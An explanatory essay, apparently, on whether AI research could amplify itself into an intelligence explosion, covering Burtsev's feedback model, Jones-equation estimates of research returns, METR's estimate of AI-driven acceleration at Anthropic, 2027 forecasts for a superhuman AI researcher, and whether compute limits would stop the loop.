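The reproduction number in Burtsev's model, R = χa/σ, may explain why. Here a is the boost that a gain in capability gives to later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives into the next system, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. Small gains amplify themselves while R is above 1.

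Burtsev measures capability, x, by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks, on a logarithmic scale. Today's level is x = 0, and x = 1 is the frontier of the present approach to AI. In slightly simplified notation, the model is

dx/dt = b(1 − x)^β e^Φ.

Here b is the pace that people and resources would set today without feedback. The factor (1 − x)^β makes progress harder as the frontier gets closer. Φ is the accumulated boost from AI's own help, and it depends on the capability AI had half a year earlier, since an improvement takes time to reach the next system. A small step in x adds χa times that step to Φ. The same step makes research harder at the rate

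σ = β/(1 − x).

The surviving fraction χ does not measure how autonomous the AI is. A lab with many human reviewers can have a high χ if they check and adopt AI-generated work efficiently, and a fully autonomous system can have a low χ if its results keep failing tests. Burtsev assumes that χ rises with capability x as 1/(1 + e^(−10x)), which gives 0.5 today (x = 0), 0.88 at x = 0.2 and above 0.99 at x = 0.5.

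With a = 6 and β = 2, these assumptions give

R = 3(1 − x)/(1 + e^(−10x)).

R starts at 1.5, so the loop already amplifies itself. R then rises as χ grows, because more of the AI's work survives into the next system, and peaks near 2.1 when x is about 0.2. After that, χ has little room left to grow, but σ keeps rising. It starts at 2 and reaches 6 at x = 0.67, where it equals the whole boost a and R falls below 1.

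A larger a only postpones this. Once χ is close to 1, R falls back below 1 at about x = 1 − β/a, which is 0.67 for a = 6 and 0.87 for a = 15. Since σ goes to infinity at the frontier, no finite boost can keep R above 1 all the way there.

Progress is fastest when R falls back to 1. If we ignore the half-year delay, this moment corresponds to peak power in a pulse, and the pace is four times its starting value. At x = 0.8, where Burtsev puts the threshold for superintelligence, the pace is still about 3.2 times its starting value because the help accumulated during the burst remains. Without feedback, the pace would have fallen to a twenty-fifth of its starting value.

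In Burtsev's full calculation, which includes the delay, AI crosses the superintelligence threshold after 11.08 years, compared with 96 years without feedback. The threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, is x = 0.5. The values of R below come from the formula, and the times are Burtsev's.

| Scenario | a | R at the start | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
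|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 |
| Weakly self-amplifying | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.50 | 2.11 | 8.40 | 11.08 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.29 | 4.50 | 4.95 |

Even feedback too weak to amplify itself brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the weakly self-amplifying scenario, R exceeds 1 only while x is between about 0.11 and 0.30, well short of AGI. That brief episode and the weaker feedback before and after it together bring superintelligence forward by 71 years. In the rapid transition, AI reaches AGI and superintelligence in a single burst, less than half a year apart.

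All these dates are illustrative. Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to put AGI in 2050, in line with two surveys of experts, and picked the values of a, β and the steepness of χ to produce contrasting behaviour. The thresholds are equally arbitrary. If the superintelligence threshold were 0.9 instead of 0.8, superintelligence without feedback would arrive after 216 years instead of 96.

Burtsev also assumes that the burst ends. The model includes a fixed frontier where research becomes impossibly hard by definition, so its scenarios aren't evidence that AI growth will stop. They do show that R may fall below 1, the condition for ending a burst, too late to prevent superintelligence. Burtsev also applies the frontier only to a single research approach, so a major discovery could extend it and set off another burst.

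The field can sustain growth even if no single lab can do so alone. Suppose two labs each have an R of 0.8 on their own, and each gains a further 0.3 from the other's discoveries. Together they have an R of 1.1, so improvements amplify themselves as they pass between the labs. Burtsev compares three labs that share their results with three that mostly keep them private. The open labs put in 20 per cent less effort, and each is below the threshold on its own, but one of them still reaches superintelligence after 12.58 years, compared with 16.53 years for the closed labs.

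### The time each loop takes

The delay in Burtsev's model limits how quickly a burst can build. A small extra gain can grow by a factor of at most R in each development cycle, just as a neutron population grows by a factor of k in each generation. If R is 2.1 and a cycle takes half a year, the gain can grow at most 4.4-fold a year. More researchers or more compute can bring growth closer to this limit, but only a larger R or a shorter cycle can raise the limit.

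Ord's analysis of generation time applies the same thought to the most extreme forecasts, in which capability becomes infinite on some finite date. Such forecasts come from continuous equations. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, state the usual condition. If the pace of growth is always at least cA^p, with p above 1, then A becomes infinite no later than

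A₀^(1−p)/(c(p − 1)),

where A₀ is the starting level. If p is at most 1 and c stays bounded, that never happens. With A₀ = 1, c = 1 per year and p = 2, A becomes infinite after exactly one year.

Real improvements arrive in steps. If the same rule updates A once a month, adding A²/12 each time, A is only about 6.9 after a year. Any finite number of these steps gives a finite total, so the curve can become vertical only if AI completes infinitely many rounds of improvement before a fixed date.

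Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the times taken by successive rounds add up to a finite total and the gains from those rounds add up to an unlimited one. Rounds lasting 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on take two years altogether, so a fixed gain per round is enough. Rounds lasting 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on also become as short as one likes, but their total time grows without limit, so no gain per round is enough, however fast the gains grow. Generation time must therefore fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite.

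Ord thinks that very unlikely. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around a model, are already short, but they improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research and would soon run out of gains. The loops that run through training and hardware take some minimum time.

This result removes the vertical line but little else. In the monthly example, A still reaches nearly six million by the end of the eighteenth month. Bostrom's 18-month model would be wrong as a literal description, but its implications would not be much more reassuring.

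If each round raises capability by the same percentage, a minimum generation time caps the growth rate. Ord combines this cap with an eventual plateau to get an explosion in four phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. Then AI takes over more of the work, each round gets shorter, and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but faster than when humans drove it. Finally, capability levels off as it nears its ceiling.

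An example with invented numbers shows how much the phases can differ. Suppose each round raises capability by 10 per cent. In a year, capability grows by a third at one round every four months and about 142-fold at one round a week. A millionfold gain takes 145 rounds, or about 48 years at the slower pace and less than three at the faster one.

Ord offers the four phases as a plausible sequence, not a forecast. They depend on the gain per round holding steady until the ceiling is close. If research gets harder before then, the fast exponential phase could be short or not happen at all.

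### Growth spurts from uneven progress

A burst could also end because AI improves some parts of AI development much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of imbalance very likely and expect it to cause "growth spurts". In their example, building a model requires two processes, and the compute costs of the two add up. If their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, overall efficiency A follows from

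1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose both start at 2, so that A is 1 and each process accounts for half the cost. If AI then improves only the second process, a tenfold improvement raises A to 1.82 and a hundredfold improvement raises it to 1.98. Even a perfect second process would raise A only to 2, because the first still costs as much as before.

The feedback weakens as the second process improves. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent. After the tenfold improvement, a further 1 per cent raises it by only 0.09 per cent. Further progress on the second process then hardly makes the AI more capable, so the AI contributes little extra to the next round.

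The neglected process is a bottleneck that limits how high overall efficiency can rise, whereas a slow stage elsewhere in research can limit how fast progress goes. The limit on efficiency is low only if the neglected process already accounts for a large share of the resources used. If it started at a tenth of the total, overall efficiency could rise tenfold before the spurt ended.

Some spurts would end because the part being improved nears its limit. If the low-level programs that run a model use a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, better programs can at most double the output. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve a lot. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may help most where checking results takes little compute, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take a lot of compute to test.

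A spurt of this kind can restart if AI learns to improve the first process as well, which would ease the old bottleneck. At Oklo, water seeped back into the rock on its own, but here the next burst depends on an ability that AI may or may not acquire. The equation holds the first process fixed, so it can't be used to estimate how long a pause would last.

Two of the paper's nine authors, writing for METR (2026), discuss several ways in which an acceleration could fizzle out. AI research could run short of data, compute or experiments, or AI could become good at improving algorithms without becoming as good at the rest of research. They find none of the evidence overwhelming and can't rule out an acceleration that is both long and rapid. The mechanisms that would end a burst are plausible, but when they would take effect is unknown.

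### Inferring the regime from a growth curve

In Burtsev's scenarios, it is hard to tell from the speed of progress whether AI research has begun to amplify itself. All five start at the same pace, although R at that moment ranges from 0 to 3.75.

Fast growth can also occur without feedback. In the scenario without it, adding people and compute to triple the baseline pace would bring AGI after 8 years, slightly sooner than in the transient takeoff, where R reaches 2.1. The two scenarios diverge after AGI, when superintelligence would take another 24 years without feedback but less than 3 in the takeoff.

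Slow growth doesn't exclude self-amplification either. Even when R peaks in the transient takeoff, progress is so gradual that a small extra gain in capability grows by only about 13 per cent a year. An observer could easily mistake this growth for the progress of a good year of ordinary research.

Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic about measurement. They propose tracking the percentage change in the pace of progress for each 1 per cent change in capability, using records that AI developers already keep. A value above 1 would be a sign of possible runaway growth. However, their theorem requires the value to stay above 1 as capability continues to rise, and the records cover only the levels of capability already reached.

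Ord argues more generally that returns over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve. Weak returns now could give way to strong ones later, or the reverse. In Burtsev's weakly self-amplifying scenario, R starts at 0.75, rises above 1 and then falls below it again. Ord still counts a measured value above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, especially if we also know which way it is moving.

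Rising growth rates are ambiguous as well. Growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and the curve would never become vertical.

A plateau is just as hard to predict, because on a curve like that of a reactor pulse the growth rate falls very little at first. If the growth rate can be measured only to within 10 per cent, the slowdown becomes detectable only when a little over three doublings remain before the plateau.

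The choice of measure can change the apparent shape of growth. If an AI improves from failing at one task in a hundred to failing at one in a million, the average number of tasks between failures grows 10,000-fold, while the success rate rises from 99 to 99.9999 per cent. For the same progress, the first measure can approach infinity as the second levels off at 100 per cent. Ord points out that METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete reliably, behaves somewhat like the first measure. It could become infinite for the kinds of task tested while the AI still lacked other abilities.

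Measuring the steps within the loop would be more useful. Burtsev would estimate how much a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity, how much of that gain reaches the next system, and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Transfers between labs matter too, since measurements at one company could miss a loop that runs through several. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. A steady fall in those times could show that growth is speeding up, and if they stopped falling, that would suggest the growth rate was nearing its cap.

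## Whether research returns fall fast enough

Negative feedback stops a reactor's power from growing only if it removes more reactivity than the reactor has in surplus. Similarly, diminishing returns would prevent an intelligence explosion only if AI research gets harder faster than better AI adds researchers to do it. People who expect an explosion and people who doubt one can agree that easy discoveries run out first, but they disagree about which of these rates is higher.

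### The Jones equation with AI labour

Most recent estimates start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives it as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. L is the amount of research labour and δ the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ sets how much extra progress extra labour brings, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

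(dA/dt)/A = δL^λ / A^β.

If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as A rises. Technology grows at a steady rate only if the number of researchers also grows, with λ times its growth rate equal to β times that of technology. Jones suggested that technology had made this possible by allowing the population to grow.

AI could supply the labour instead. Suppose AI can do all the research as well as people can. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency, or L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives

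dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With compute fixed, growth accelerates only if the exponent 1 + λ − β is above 1, so λ must exceed β. When λ exceeds β, each discovery speeds up research by adding labour more than it slows research by using up an easy idea.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which leads to very different futures on the two sides of the line:

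| | Exponent | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 months | 4.7 years |
| λ = β | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 | 0.7 | 6.5 years | 30 years |

In every row, efficiency ends up about a thousand times as high as it began. Even in the bottom row, where progress slows, AI labour greatly shortens the time this takes. With the same β and a fixed human workforce, the ten doublings would take about 344 years.

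Treating efficiency gains as extra AI labour is less secure than the algebra. Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and does not directly model AI becoming more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. Chan and colleagues distinguish algorithms that reduce the compute needed to run a model, which allow proportionally more copies, from algorithms that make training more efficient, which produce a better model. To count a better model as extra labour, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, which they call potentially questionable. This assumption could also understate the gain, because even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

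### What falling research productivity shows

The best-known historical evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of a technology by the effective number of researchers working on it and found that this measure of research productivity had fallen in many fields. The eighteen-fold fall in semiconductors that Thorstad cites is one of their results.

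Such a fall shows that β is above zero, but β must be at least as large as λ to rule out an explosion. For chips, β is well below λ. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. Sustaining that growth took an eighteen-fold rise in research effort, or about 7 per cent a year. At steady growth, λ/β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, or about 5 here. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2.

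The ratio λ/β is called the return to research, and an explosion requires it to exceed 1. Semiconductors, a standard example of ideas getting harder to find, are well above that threshold. If chip research had needed only labour, and each doubling in transistors had doubled that labour, progress would have accelerated. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimated β at about 3 when λ is 1, which gives a return of about a third. Whether the history of research supports an explosion or rules one out therefore depends on which field AI research resembles.

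### Estimates for software

Software is a closer comparison. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) surveys methods for fitting equations like Jones's, from simple ratios of growth rates to Bayesian statistics, and applies them to several cases, including software. Cunningham and colleagues cite this paper and Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) as evidence that past software discoveries do not sustain acceleration by themselves. In Jones's terms, β is above zero for software too. Eth and Davidson nevertheless argue that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does the research.

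These works are not independent measurements. Davidson and Houlden write in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues made in 2024. An error in those estimates would affect all of them.

Chan and colleagues take their figures from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Its central estimates of λ/β for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one is entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues used the averages, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, to calculate that each doubling of efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the last.

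This value of λ exceeds the maximum of 1 in Ord's version of the equation. Lowering λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 would put the return at 0.99, just below the threshold of 1. A fresh fit to the data would also change β, so this does not refute the estimate, but it shows that the averages are close to the threshold.

Chan and colleagues list several ways the estimates could be wrong. Compute grew rapidly during the period they cover, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from larger computers, which would make the returns look too high. The estimates also leave out much of what developers do after the main training run, such as further training and building better tools for using the model, and this would make the returns look too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. If researchers in neighbouring fields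 also contributed and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimates could be too high or too low. Economists have tested equations of this kind only on growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion would be.

A constant β may also hide a sudden drop in returns. Researchers have often noticed that AI agents working alone on an algorithm soon hit diminishing returns. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) formalises this observation. As an illustration separate from that model, suppose an agent can find twenty improvements of 5 per cent each, but no more. It raises efficiency about 2.7-fold and then stops. Measuring its returns over the first ten improvements would give no warning of this. A more capable successor might find further improvements, but only if the first agent's gains are enough to produce that successor.

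Ho and Whitfill conclude that historical data will not settle the matter and that experiments would be the most useful next step.

### The September 2026 calibration

AI has not yet taken over all of AI research, so the simple condition that λ exceeds β does not apply directly today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore uses a condition that also covers partial automation. Three factors must multiply to more than 1:

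- the return to research, which is λ/β in Jones's equation;
- the response of research effort to AI capability;
- the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

With full automation and labour as the only input, efficiency and labour rise together, so the last two factors multiply to exactly 1 and the condition becomes λ/β > 1. While people still do part of the work, their product could be much smaller.

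For the first factor, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Following a 2024 study, they assume that efficiency triples each year. Research effort includes staff and compute, both for experiments and for running AI researchers. Staff at leading labs have grown two- or threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that effort also triples. The return to research is then ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

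The last factor comes from Epoch AI's data on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with training compute. The estimate is 6.5, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would add the same amount. They consider this the best-measured factor, though some evidence suggests that better algorithms help large models more than small ones.

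The remaining factor is the hardest to measure. The other two are 1 and 6.5, so it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.154, for the product of all three to exceed 1. Each extra point on the index would have to add about 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

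To see how far research is from that level, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. The two models are 16 points apart. At the time of that release, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or 0.087 per point, which they round to 9 per cent.

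Multiplying the three factors gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index, which raises research effort by about 48 per cent. Effort would need to double to reach the threshold, which would have required staff to become nearly twelve times as productive over the same 16 points.

### How far the 9 per cent could be wrong

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from a survey in which staff judged their own productivity, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, those gains would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

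Research as a whole also speeds up less than its engineers do, because experiments need compute as well as labour. If labour accounted for half of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour would only double the total, and the figure would fall from 8.7 to 4.3 per cent a point. The models also do not match, since the survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview while the 16 points measure the distance to Opus 4.8.

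But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have been worth much more than the first. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came with the last four points, each added 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the value of a point is rising. They cite an Anthropic test in which AI and human researchers chose what to do next in a research project. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

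A second method in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does not rely on surveys. A one-point rise in the index appears to be equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers gives the effect on total research effort. Even at 30 per cent, a lab would have to spend at least half its research budget this way for the effect to reach 0.154. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the actual share and think it is probably still low. It may be growing fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had increased 100-fold in six months. The estimate of 15 to 30 per cent is also weak, because it relies on work from 2023 and combines two studies of different tasks.

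The return to research is also uncertain enough to change the result. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still trebled, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point, below the estimated 9. But if the surge in AI coding made research effort grow tenfold while efficiency trebled, the return would be 0.48 and the threshold would rise to 32 per cent. A reliable calculation needs both growth rates from the same companies over the same period, but the compute figures for models released since 2024 are poor.

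Labs could fill most of these gaps. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of recent models, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also want a randomised trial that gives some researchers a more capable model than others. Nobody has directly measured how much one extra point of capability adds to research.

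### Why Google and METR reached different conclusions

Two accounts from inside leading labs, published within a month of each other, appear to disagree about whether AI is speeding up its own development. One of them, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development but not significantly accelerating the process end to end. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate and that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to extra compute and investment in the organisation.

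At the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

Both statements can be true. When ideas get harder to find, research effort has to grow just to keep progress steady. If the return to research is 1 and efficiency triples each year, effort must triple each year too. AI could supply part of that increase and be a major factor in progress without making progress any faster. More frequent model releases do not prove that progress has sped up, because each release can be a smaller improvement.

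METR, by contrast, estimated an actual change in Anthropic's pace of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

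When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. This may be because earlier figures for Anthropic understated its progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Either way, an industry average well below Anthropic's figure is consistent with Google's steady trend, and AI may have helped some labs more than others.

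Google and METR also attribute faster progress to different causes. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking this reasoning, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

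*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public statement from August that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of AI progress, as METR estimates, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) works through the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress combines better software with more compute, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total on its own. Software progress in turn depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour would have to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra works at METR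 but took no part in the assessment behind the estimate and did not see the redacted evidence.

Diminishing returns raise the requirement further. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that researchers would now need to be about ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as fast.

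A twelvefold gain is also roughly what the September calibration would have required over 16 points. But newer models presumably score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point is smaller. The latest increase alone is more informative. If the productivity gain rose from fourfold to twelvefold, the increase exceeded 15 per cent a point only if the models improved by fewer than about seven points in that time, or fewer than four if labour accounts for half of research effort. These reports are as informal as the earlier ones, so they suggest that research has moved closer to the threshold but do not show that it has crossed it.

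### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, brought its forecasts forward sharply because of METR's estimate. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had changed the forecast dates only slightly and expressed somewhat more confidence in the group's methods. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had put the chance of that speedup by November below 4 per cent.

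All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They reached this view by several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
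| Extend self-reported gains in labour productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rising automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in how much each index point adds to the speed of software research | July or December 2027 |
| Use their full model, keeping only runs that match today's 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

Agreement among these methods is weaker support than it seems, because several depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. If the 1.4-fold acceleration across all developers were the better guide, and AI caused 80 per cent of it, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.3-fold instead of 1.7-fold. The full model gives a later date if its runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because it then projects slower growth.

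Cunningham and colleagues use their calibration to ask whether progress would keep accelerating if human labour and compute stopped growing. Lifland and colleagues mainly forecast when AI will be able to replace human researchers, and both labour and compute can keep growing until then. Their straight-line extrapolation does not require further acceleration. AI could therefore take over research in 2027 even if Cunningham and colleagues' September estimate of 0.56 was correct at the time.

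The forecast also doesn't establish what happens after the takeover. One of the calculations it cites, a simple model by Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. The estimates of λ and β are meant to test essentially that condition.

Even if the condition fails, replacing human researchers could set off a large burst of progress. In the fading case from the first table, where λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, if automation suddenly gives a lab 100 times as much research labour, progress becomes ten times as fast (100^0.5) and then slows as ideas get harder to find. If compute stays fixed, the pace returns to its old level only after algorithmic efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2,000. If efficiency had been doubling every four and a half months before automation, that growth would take about 20 months.

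## Whether limited compute would stop the loop

Most estimates of research returns treat labour as the only input to research. But AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. If better software increases the number of AI researchers but not the number of chips, the loop could weaken even when returns to labour are high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks this among the strongest objections to a runaway driven by software alone.

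### Three uses of compute

An AI company uses its chips to train models, run experiments, and run trained models, which is called inference. Running AI systems that do research is one use of inference. When compute is short, every chip is busy, but the company can still move chips from one use to another.

Too little training compute would make it harder to turn a discovery into a better model. A better training method would still improve the next model on the same chips, but only as far as the gain in efficiency allowed. Too little compute for experiments would slow discovery because ideas would have to wait to be tested. Too little inference compute would limit how many AIs could do research at once.

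Inference looks the least scarce of the three. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day. A model produces about 500,000 tokens on research work that takes a person a day, so OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way would put the number between 2 million and 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models, and it counts all of OpenAI's inference, including what now serves customers.

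Extra inference can also stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

The dispute about compute is mainly about experiments, because they already take most of the compute that goes into research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of this compute at OpenAI in 2024, and the final training of released models only 10 per cent.

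### How far labour can replace experiments

Researchers who are short of compute can choose their experiments more carefully, design smaller ones or learn more from each. A standard formula for how much this helps is

R = [½L^q + ½E^q]^(1/q),

where R is research output, L is labour, E is experimental compute and q describes how easily one can replace the other. Choose units so that all three quantities equal 1 today, and hold E at 1.

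If substitution is poor, with q = −1, the formula becomes R = 2/(1/L + 1), so output can at most double, however much labour the company adds. If substitution is easy, with q = ½, then R = (½√L + ½)², and a hundredfold increase in labour raises output about thirtyfold.

Economists usually describe the same property by the elasticity of substitution, which here equals 1/(1 − q).

| q | Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
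|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 (as a limit) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| ½ | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

Fixed compute caps output whenever the elasticity is below 1, but the cap can be high. At an elasticity of 0.83, it is 32 times today's output. The cap also depends on the equal weights, which imply that 1 per cent more labour and 1 per cent more compute would raise today's output by the same amount. If compute had a weight of only a tenth, the cap at q = −1 would be 10 times today's output instead of 2.

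Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a runaway with fixed compute. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, an explosion requires λ in Jones's equation (the benefit of extra research effort) to exceed β (how quickly ideas get harder to find), just as it does without a compute constraint. If the elasticity is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed β. The average estimates for AI research, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, would meet this condition only if labour's share were above 72 per cent. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

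### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research between people and compute from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy much more compute per employee. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the ratio will hardly change. The elasticity is the percentage increase in compute per employee for each 1 per cent increase in wages relative to the price of compute.

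The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, compute and labour would be easy to substitute for each other, and a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output about 35-fold even with no extra compute.

Their other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. If researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's largest, and that model grows tenfold, the same compute can run only a tenth as many tests. The estimated elasticity was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company also runs more experiments.

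AI companies' past spending fits both the view that compute and labour can replace each other and the view that they cannot. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which looks like they were substituting compute for labour. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for these experiments, as they would if labour could not replace them.

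Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The baseline uses better data. But if raw compute were the correct measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed the answer completely.

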